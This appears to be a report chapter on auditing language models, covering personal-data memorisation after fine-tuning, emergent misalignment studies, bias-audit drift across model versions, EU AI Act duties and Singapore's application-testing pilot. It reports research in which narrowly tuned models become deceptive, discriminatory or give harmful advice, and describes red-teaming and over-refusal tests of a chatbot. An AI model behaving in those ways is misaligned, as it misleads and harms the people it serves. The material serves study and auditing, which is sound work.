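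Personal data that appears only in the training inputs can leak too, though the evidence is less clear. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tuned models on 26,306 German hospital records. The task was to write follow-up plans, so the models were not trained to produce the patients' names. The researchers then gave the models the text just before a name, along with its first letter. A small Llama model completed 25 names correctly before tuning and an average of 46 afterwards, but results varied widely between training runs. The larger Llama-3.1-8B completed 83 before tuning and 48 afterwards.

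How often a name occurred in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. Deleting repeated records is still sensible, but a client can't assume a name is safe because it occurs only once.

### Removing personal data

The company can remove personal data from the chats before training, but some may remain. In the model card for Privacy Filter, a tool for this purpose, OpenAI (2026) reports that the filter found about 98% of the personal data in a standard test set. If 5,000 chats contained two personal details each, a tool that worked equally well on them would miss about 200 of the 10,000 details. The filter may also do worse on a company's own booking codes, since OpenAI had to tune it further to get good results on a dataset with unusual account numbers.

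Cleaning can also make the assistant less useful. Furukawa and Oprea cleaned their data with a widely used program that replaces personal details with labels such as "PERSON". Models trained on the cleaned data sometimes wrote these labels in their replies. On tasks that required personal details the user had supplied, such as editing an email, only 64.3% of the medical model's replies had no stray labels, compared with 100% without cleaning. The program also missed nearly half of the locations. Replacing each real name with an invented one might avoid the stray labels, but the client would have to test that too.

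Szep and colleagues tried changing the training instead. Differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds random noise, reduced the small model's average from 46 extracted names to 27. In a test of the larger model, it did not help (50 names, compared with 48). Further training that rewarded the larger model for withholding names reduced the count to 3 but made its follow-up plans slightly worse. A defence that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on another.

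### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

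Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws in the code weren't enough on their own. The tuned model also differed from one whose refusals had simply failed. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model showing the effect can still refuse a direct request for harm. A refusal test could therefore miss the problem.

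Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data, in several families of models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared many of these cases under the same conditions. They tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. Their measure is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred:

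shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived users in 20% of answers before tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.5. The average shift across all datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral's shift may partly reflect a loss of ability. Qwen's may be low because the tuning method changed less of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues tuned each model once on each dataset, so another training run could give somewhat different results.

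The eight questions from the original experiment were a good guide to the overall size of the change but often did not show what had changed. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 on these questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, so a client that asked only these questions would have found nothing wrong.

### Disputes over the cause and the size

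Researchers have proposed several explanations. One is that the model already contains something like a malicious or careless character, learned from its original training data, and that bad examples strengthen it. Several teams have found directions in models' activations that increase or reduce the behaviour, which supports this explanation. Another is that the model learns the intention the examples imply, which fits the security-class result. Other explanations involve the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so nobody has tested them against one another.

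Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Controlling for reply length also removed most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had attributed to a little good training.

The measured misalignment rate also depends on how answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd data, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A rate of about 5% therefore doesn't prove that a client's data contains bad advice.

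### How likely is this with ordinary client data?

Broad misalignment looks unlikely if the client's chats contain honest, competent replies. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no shift. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on legal, cybersecurity and engineering data and found little change in traits such as toxicity and honesty. Their datasets had only about 500 to 1,100 examples, and they stopped training early, so longer training on more data could have a larger effect.

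The booking study used philosophical questions from Betley and colleagues' work, but it reports different failures, which don't show that the model has become malicious. A model that answers a question about the meaning of life with booking advice has become too narrow, and one that adds a customer's details to its answer has memorised them.

However, real chats are messier than the controls, because staff make mistakes and some companies train them to discourage refund claims. If many replies mislead customers, the data starts to resemble the bad advice that researchers use to cause emergent misalignment on purpose. None of these studies sampled typical clients' datasets, so we can't use them to put a percentage on the risk.

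Leading models are poor at predicting from the training data whether tuning will cause unwanted behaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a planned tuning run and 100 training examples, and asked whether a particular bad behaviour would increase. On a set where it increased in half the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance. A more elaborate system that also used results from earlier tuning runs reached 69.7%. That may be accurate enough to flag data for a closer look, but it can't replace testing the tuned model.

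*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied between questions, so an auditor can't assume that good answers to a few questions mean good answers to the rest. It also found that a model's activations before tuning partly predicted which answers would get worse, so the starting model may offer some clues about where tuning will cause problems.

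### Checks for the tuned model

A client-tuned model needs a canary test and a search for real customers' details, neither of which its starting model needed. For the search, the auditor can prompt both models with customers' names and the first lines of their chats, then compare how often each gives the right code or address. Customers who object to the use of their data may want to know the result, so the client should record which chats were used in training.

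The auditor also has to ask the tuned model about subjects unrelated to bookings, such as philosophy, family disputes and money. A program can check every reply against the list of names, codes and addresses in the training data, so this check doesn't depend on an automated judge. Common names will produce some false matches, and the auditor can estimate how many by running the same check on the starting model's replies.

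This test has to be large. If one reply in 1,000 leaks a customer's details, an assistant that answers 10,000 messages a day will produce about ten leaks a day. An auditor needs about 3,000 independent replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

Auditors can also test the same replies for emergent misalignment, scoring deception, discrimination and harmful advice separately. If these scores get worse, the client can tune a second model on the same customer messages, paired with replies that experienced staff have corrected. If the second model behaves well, the original replies in the training data are the likely cause, and the client should correct them before training the model it plans to release.

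## A venture-screening audit repeated over 13 months: when an audit result expires

An audit describes a model on the day of the test. Afterwards the provider can change or withdraw the model, and the client can retrain it. In a 13-month study of models that decided which start-ups to fund, the preference for founders from elite universities persisted through every change of model, but its size changed. After a year, only one of the four models in the first audit was still available under its old name. An audit report should therefore record which version the auditor tested and list the changes that call for a new test. EU law makes some clients responsible for the models and systems they modify, but its main test for tuned models measures computation, which is a poor guide to changes in safety.

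### 248,400 investment decisions

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran a correspondence test on models acting as venture capitalists. Each model read a short pitch for a language-learning app, decided whether to invest, and named an amount in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Each of the 36 names suggested a man or woman from one of six groups: white American, French, Han Chinese, Latino, Kurdish or Roma. The founder had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, or at a less prestigious university in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

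The names and universities combine into 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, which gives 5,400 decisions per run. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, six models judged the same pitch again and five new pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 decisions.

The study measures the preference for elite universities with Cohen's d:

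d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for other founders) ÷ standard deviation of the amounts.

A founder who gets no investment counts as zero. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Facchini studies how long a measurement of the preference for elite-university degrees stays accurate, and doesn't claim that the preference is unfair. A degree from an elite university is not a protected trait.

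### GPT-4.1 a year later

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only original model that Facchini could retest under the same name. The prompts were identical, character for character. The table shows six of the study's nine effects, in units of d, comparing other names with white American names and foreign universities with US ones.

| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
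| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders an average of €16,950 more than other founders. A year later, the difference was €12,966, and the advantage of French names had disappeared.

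For these particular names, the elite and French effects fell by more than random variation between calls can explain. The evidence of change is weaker for names in general. A joint test showed that the nine effects had changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect had changed significantly after Facchini corrected for testing nine. The joint test may also overstate the evidence, because such tests tend to find too many differences when they combine many effects and use only a few dozen names. Facchini could rule out a change of 0.2 or more in five of the nine effects, including the elite one. A year-old audit would still have been roughly right about those five, but wrong about French founders.

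GPT-4.1's elite effect moved by only 0.01 between September and October 2026, which suggests that the larger change over the year was real. But in the same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, although the fall could be chance. Facchini repeated each of these tests only once, so the study can't show how much a model's results normally vary from day to day. This is its most important gap, since two results a year apart could differ without any lasting change in the model.

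### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by altering safety filters, default settings or hardware. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. OpenAI's documentation warns that the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output.

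Product drift occurs when a provider replaces or removes a model. Since October 8, 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a deployer who changed nothing now gets answers from a different model. Two of the four models from 2025 have been retired, and a third, DeepSeek-V3.1, is no longer available through the service Facchini used. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

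Version drift could explain why GPT-4.1's results changed, but OpenAI could also have replaced the model without changing its name. Facchini can't tell which happened, partly because the 2025 test didn't record which model answered.

### The retired models and their successors

When a provider is about to retire a model, deployers usually move to the provider's newer one. The table compares the elite effect in each pair, as d and as the average difference in euros.

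| Older model → newer model | d, older | d, newer | Euros, older | Euros, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 → Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

The two measures give different impressions in three of the four pairs. Mistral's d more than doubled even though the difference in euros fell, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's d hardly changed, while the difference in euros nearly doubled. An auditor should choose the measure before the test. Founders would probably care more about the difference in euros.

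DeepSeek's newer model also favored elite founders in a different way. Half the founders were elite, so the overall funding rates imply that V3.1 funded about 62% of elite founders and 55% of the others, while V4 Pro funded about 91% and 57%. The impact ratio therefore fell from 0.89 to 0.63. For a protected group, this drop would turn a pass under the four-fifths rule into a failure. But among founders who were funded, the elite founders' advantage shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts paid would have reported an improvement.

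Every newer model differed from its predecessor when Facchini tested all nine effects together. On the elite effect alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Facchini measured OpenAI's two models on the same day but measured the models in the other pairs a year apart, so some of the differences within those pairs may come from changes in how the providers ran the models.

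The direction of the preference was much steadier. Elite founders got more money on average in all 16 runs with the language-learning pitch, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. When six models judged six pitches each, the effect was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and statistically clear in 33. The other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size of the effect also depended on the pitch. For each of the other five models, the largest effect across pitches was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. By comparison, GPT-4.1's effect in 2025 was only about 1.3 times its effect a year later. Every model judged the pitches in the same order, so some of the variation between pitches could come from changes during the test. Even so, an auditor who tests a single pitch may misjudge the effect's size for other start-ups from the first day.

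### How much notice providers give

Facchini read the public documentation and contracts of the five model providers and of Together AI, the service that ran DeepSeek's models. None of the companies promised in their contracts to keep a particular model the same. Notice periods appear in online documentation, which the companies can edit at any time.

| Company | Stated notice for standard models | Notice given for a model in the study |
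|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | none | 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | no retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | unknown |

Facchini could compare practice with a stated notice period for only two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company didn't say whether those reasons applied here. Two cases are too few to show how often providers give less notice than they promise. One person coded all the documents with a language model's help. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms.

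New York's Local Law 144 accepts a bias audit for a year, which is longer than even the promised periods. If an employer audited a hiring tool built on GPT-4.1 in mid-September 2026, the audit would have eight months left when OpenAI shuts the model down.

### Benchmark scores across open models

Organisations also quote safety scores for a family of models after a new release has replaced the one tested. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, measured how much such scores change. They tested three successive releases from each of four open families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three versions of the prompt.

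Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one release to the next. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce about 2.2 points. The newer model scored lower in 19 of 40 comparisons, so a deployer can't assume that an upgrade will keep or improve a score. Accuracy on BBQ changed most, by an average of 14.6 points. Qwen's accuracy rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. Some scores hardly changed, such as Mistral's on TruthfulQA, which stayed within 1.2 points across all three releases.

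The models were small, with at most 12 billion weights, and four of the five benchmarks were modified versions. The researchers cut off replies after 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), although one prompt asked the model to reason before answering. A newer model that gives longer explanations could lose points for an unfinished answer, so part of the 8 points may reflect a change in style.

Fan and colleagues' scores went up and down, while Facchini's elite effect always kept its direction. Much of this difference is probably because Facchini needed a preference that was large and present in every model, and such a preference was likely to persist. The French-name effect in GPT-4.1, which was not selected this way, disappeared within a year.

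### Keeping an audit up to date

Facchini proposes testing a whole class of models, such as a provider's successive releases, instead of one. Such an audit could have shown an investor that the next model would probably favour elite founders too. The investor could then have removed universities from the profiles before switching. But the investor couldn't have predicted from the audit that DeepSeek's next model would fund nine in ten elite founders, and would still have had to test the new model before using it.

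If every response included a record of the model that wrote it, a deployer could detect a replacement like Google's without reading the company's changelog. The model's name isn't always enough, because Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the name in its replies stayed the same. The record would also need a fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the provider alters the filters, settings or hardware. A deployer who saw a new fingerprint would know only that something had changed, and would have to run a new test to find out whether it mattered.

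The deployer has to keep records too. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the files from 2025 had survived. An auditor should save the exact prompts, scoring rules and settings along with the results.

Fan and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to a model's weights, size, tuning method, conversation format or way of splitting text into tokens. Facchini would add retirement notices, redirects and changed fingerprints. These triggers make more sense than a fixed yearly date, because a model can change the day after an audit or stay the same for two years. But they don't work for changes that the provider doesn't disclose.

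A deployer can look for undisclosed changes by running a small, fixed test at regular intervals. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of noticing that d has moved by 0.2. If half the calls in each run describe elite founders and the calls are independent, the number needed per run is roughly

n = 8 × (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 1,570,

where 2.8 reflects the 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. A weekly test would therefore produce two or three false alarms a year. The deployer should first run it on several days close together to learn how much the results normally vary, then order a full audit only if an unusual result appears again in a second run.

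Deployers can avoid provider-side drift by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Together AI's removal of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, didn't affect anyone who had already downloaded the weights. Deployers would control every change, but they would also have to install security fixes themselves and decide when the model had become too old.

### When a client becomes responsible for a high-risk system

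Clients also fine-tune models or put them to new uses. Under the EU's AI Act, this can make a client legally responsible for the result. The Act calls the responsible company the "provider", even if it only adapted someone else's system. The term "legal provider" distinguishes it from the company that supplies the model.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. Venture screening isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as it stood on July 27, 2026. A client becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

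- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- makes a substantial modification to a system that was already high-risk and remains so;
- changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the system's original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Building a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot counts as a change of purpose, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026).

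Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds video analysis. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is harder to say whether a modification is substantial if the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, lowers the cut-off score or uses it for more senior jobs, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on such cases.

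Whether a retrained tool needs a new assessment depends largely on how broadly the vendor described future changes in the original one. A vendor that planned for yearly retraining may not need one, even if the tool's treatment of different groups shifts slightly each time. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. These checks would address gradual drift but add to companies' costs. A vendor could also set limits in advance, such as a minimum impact ratio that every retrained version must meet.

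The Act also requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to declare the accuracy that users can expect. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that, if the maker retrains the system, this figure should describe the training recipe, because the results of one trained version don't describe the next. It proposes stating how often a run of the recipe fails to meet the required standard. An auditor would need the recipe and the training data to check that figure by repeating the training. For the recipes in the paper, training took minutes to hours of computing, so getting access may be harder than paying for the computation.

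The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, left the three conditions in Article 25 unchanged but gave more detail about the help a client can expect. Where relevant, the original legal provider must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that clients must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a client should check the terms before building. The amended article also lists AI models among the supplies that require a written agreement between the two companies on information and technical access.

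The package took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

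### One third of the original training compute

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models that clients tune, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a client as the legal provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A client generally becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

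For many language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on 15 trillion tokens, and a client then tunes it on 12 million tokens, roughly 9 million words.

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | one third of the original | 2.4 × 10²³ |
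| Client's tuning | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10⁶) | 5.76 × 10¹⁷ |

The tuning is about 417,000 times below the threshold. Ten passes through the data would still leave it about 42,000 times below. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the amount of text matters. The client would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If the client doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10²³ operations for a model like this one. The tuning is also below that threshold, at about 1/58,000 of it. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

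The rule applies only to clients and other outside companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much compute it uses. When a client uses a provider's tuning service, it may be unclear which of them modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor.

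### Is compute a good test?

Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, without running safety tests, and a single rule works for models of different sizes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the high threshold spares most companies that tune models from the duties of a legal provider. For most models, those duties are mainly to document the modification, have a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. Linking such paperwork to the amount of training is reasonable, since a larger modification usually involves more data.

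The test is much less suitable for deciding when a model needs a new safety audit. Tuning runs far below the threshold can weaken refusals, even when the training data is harmless. This limitation of the test matters most for models with systemic risk, whose legal providers must also assess and reduce serious dangers. The Commission argues that a client should take on these duties after a very large modification because the original provider can't foresee how it will change the risk. But providers can't reliably foresee the effects of small modifications either.

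*Beyond Training* (2026) raises another objection, that a developer can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that compliance is also hard to verify because regulators rely on the figures that companies report. This hardly matters for a client hundreds of thousands of times below the limit, but it could matter for a company near the limit.

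According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg have proposed classifying modifications by kind instead. They would treat system prompts, retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and more extensive fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and removing safeguards as substantial. This test would catch a client that deliberately removes a model's refusals using very little compute. But it would still need a way to separate minor from extensive fine-tuning. A client that tunes a model on a few thousand harmless examples might call the change minor even if refusals fell by half.

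The most direct test would compare the model's behaviour before and after tuning. It would cost more than a compute estimate, and the result would depend on the choice of questions, judge and random seed, so it would be harder to turn into a legal threshold. But an auditor doesn't need a precise legal threshold and can treat any change to the weights as a reason to repeat the safety tests.

A company can fall below the compute threshold and still have duties under Article 25. A recruitment firm that turned the 8-billion-parameter model into a CV-ranking tool would not become the model's legal provider, but it would be responsible for a high-risk system from December 2027. A travel company that tuned the same model to answer booking questions would normally fall under neither rule, so neither would require it to check whether tuning had weakened the model's refusals. Data protection law would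 still cover its customers' details.

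## Singapore's and NIST's trials of testing whole applications

A travel company that wants to test its booking assistant has few worked examples to copy, but trials run by Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provide some. In Singapore, outside testers examined 17 applications and struggled most with finding suitable test data. NIST tested applications with scripted questions, with people trying to break them and with ordinary users, and the three methods led to different assessments of the risk. The trials show more about how to test applications than about how safe they are, because Singapore left the results with the participants and NIST published detailed scores for only three applications.

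### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it owns, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot from February 2025 (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the US. They worked in ten industries, such as banking, healthcare and technology. Every application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and the tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or ran it.

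Most of the applications were office tools. Fifteen summarised text and 13 answered questions from documents, while only three used a model to direct an agent. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and 12 involved a person in the workflow. The pilot's lessons therefore come mainly from supervised tools and are less informative about agents that act alone.

Deployers worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, then about breaking their industry's rules and about harmful content. The specific risks varied by product. Standard Chartered, whose tool drafts emails for wealth managers, was concerned about rules on investment advice. Fourtitude, which makes customer-service chatbots for Malaysian public bodies, wanted to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities. The testers of MIND Interview's candidate-screening tool calculated impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined,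 as New York's hiring law requires.

Some teams chose which risks to test by rating every item on a long general list. Others asked what mattered most to the deployer and the people affected. The AI Verify Foundation found the second approach faster, but a deployer that uses it may later have to explain to a regulator why it left out a particular risk.

Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or producing relevant test data. Ten teams simulated unusual situations, nine used data specific to the application, seven did red-teaming and only five used public benchmarks. Testers used the benchmarks for risks that look similar in many products, such as toxic content, and never to check answers against a deployer's own documents. These choices are useful evidence about which model-level tests carry over to applications, although firms that sell custom tests have a commercial reason to prefer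 them.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital uses a version of Anthropic's Claude to summarise colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on the tissue removed. The application also uses US guidelines to recommend when the patient should have another examination. A wrong fact or recommendation could harm a patient. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a popular open-source measure of summary quality and wanted to know whether it could trust that score.

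In its case study, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe added more detailed checks and compared them with the existing score:

1. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports, with the correct facts and recommendations marked by medical experts.
2. It changed the application's prompt so that the model listed eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, in a fixed format.
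3. A program compared each fact with the experts' answer.
4. Another check compared the recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
5. Further programs looked for contradictions. A report with no adenomas (a type of polyp), for example, cannot have a largest adenoma. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a set of rules, to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the model had extracted.

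The hospital kept the scores confidential, but the case study reports that the application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen when several findings lead to the same advice. Suppose a patient needs an early repeat examination if there are many polyps or if one is large. A model that miscounts the polyps will still give the right advice to a patient with a large one, but the same mistake could delay the examination of a patient with many small ones. A test of final recommendations alone would count the first patient's case as a success.

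The checks also had faults. SoftServe found unusual cases that its coded guidelines didn't cover, and some recommendations whose basis in the guidelines was unclear. It reports that extracting the facts one at a time seemed more accurate than extracting all eight together. But it appears to have used the one-at-a-time method to prepare the reference data, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

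The test took the two teams about 30 hours, and the model cost very little to run. Testing a hundred reports can reveal common faults but gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 95 recommendations were correct, the true rate could plausibly lie between 89% and 98%. With 950 correct out of 1,000, the range would narrow to between 93% and 96%. The case study mentions 1,000 examples as a target for estimating accuracy in real use.

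### An airport chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions. Unlike the hospital's tool, it is open to the public, so the airport had to consider both people who needed help and people who would try to misuse it. Two firms, PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI, tested it. PRISM Eval used a program that made thousands of attempts to draw out six kinds of harmful content over several turns of conversation. Guardrails AI tested for invented information, toxic replies and over-refusal. It worked with airport staff to create profiles of typical users, then had people and a language model write large numbers of questions those users might ask.

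The measure of over-refusal was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered, because they were within its job and its documents covered them. A chatbot can score better on this measure while wrongly refusing more requests. If five of its ten refusals are wrong, it scores 50%, but if 100 of its 1,000 refusals are wrong, it scores 10%, despite turning away 20 times as many travellers with a legitimate question. An auditor should therefore also report wrong refusals as a share of all legitimate requests.

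The AI Verify Foundation published no scores for the airport. The foundation and IMDA had agreed not to ask participants for their test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. As a result, nobody can tell from the pilot how many applications failed or whether the testing made them better.

Testers also depended on deployers for access. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered them, and in four they could not trace enough of what happened inside the application. Access affects the result. Advai refined its attacks on a fact-checking agent run by the Singapore group Checkmate because it knew how each step passed work to the next. A clean result from a tester who could see only the chat window is weaker evidence, so an audit report should list what the tester could see and what the deployer withheld.

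### Trusting automated judges

Thirteen or 14 of the 17 teams used a language model as a judge, and about as many used human reviewers. The pilot report's text and table give slightly different counts. The AI Verify Foundation considers automated judges unavoidable in many large tests, for example to assess whether a summary is complete. It recommends checking them extensively against human experts and monitoring them afterwards. PwC, one of the testing firms, warns that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family as the model it is scoring, though PwC had not seen this in its own work.

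A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Several tools measure an answer's "faithfulness" to a set of documents, which can mean that the documents support the answer or merely that they don't contradict it. If an airline's assistant says that a lounge has showers and the documents don't mention showers, the answer is faithful only under the second definition.

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low failure rate, because most of the answers it sees are good:

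measured rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly flagged.

Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and the judge catches 90% of wrong answers but also flags 5% of good ones. The measured error rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate from the measured one. But if the 5% estimate comes from 100 good answers that people have checked, the judge's real false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%, and a rate of 7% would be enough to explain the entire result.

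Checking answers with a simple program avoids some of this uncertainty when they have a fixed form, as the hospital's did. Another option is to give the judge only part of the scoring. The New Zealand Government's *Humanising the machine* describes how a team used GPT-4o-mini to score tone and plain language with eight true-or-false statements, then compared its scores with human ones. People scored whether answers were complete and met the user's need, because they were quicker at it.

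### IMDA's Starter Kit

IMDA used the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies to write voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). They are meant mainly for testing before launch. A deployer identifies the relevant risks, sets pass marks, tests the application, and decides from the results whether it is ready. The 2025 draft covered four risks, and the final version adds bias in decisions.

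| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to test separately | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Questions within and outside its field | Retrieval | Singaporean and ASEAN sets in development |
| Bias in decisions | Compare groups; change one trait | Model, system prompt, input filters | None |
| Undesirable content | What it produces, how easily, and over-refusal | Filters, system prompt | AILuminate, for Western countries |
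| Data leakage | What it reveals, how easily, and over-refusal | Filters, system prompt | None |
| Adversarial prompts | Direct attacks and prompt injection | Filters, system prompt | Several, mainly as sources of attack methods |

The last column shows how far IMDA thinks deployers can reuse general tests. A deployer can reuse a public collection of tests for undesirable content if it fits the country. IMDA recommends no public collection for bias, because the definition of fairness and the relevant criteria differ with each use. The two bias tests are essentially the impact ratio and the correspondence test, which the deployer has to build from its own cases. The test for data leakage depends on which records the application can reach.

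IMDA recommends testing the complete application first and examining its parts if the results are disappointing. This saves work, but in the hospital's test the final answer could be right even when an earlier step had failed. This suggests that deployers of high-stakes applications should check the important steps even when the overall result looks good.

### A realistic test environment

In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute gave more detailed advice on setting up such tests. It said evaluators should use the application as customers do, with all its filters and tools running, and reproduce its memory, including earlier conversations that could affect its replies. The tools should respond as the real ones would, and the test system should be isolated so that it can't affect live services.

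For the airline's assistant, this means that the tester should start some conversations with an existing history. A returning customer may have cancelled one booking last week and now be asking about another, and the assistant could confuse the two. The tester should also sometimes make the booking system unavailable or have it return a garbled reply, since the assistant might then invent a confirmation. Test refunds should go to a copy of the payment system so that mistakes don't pay out real money.

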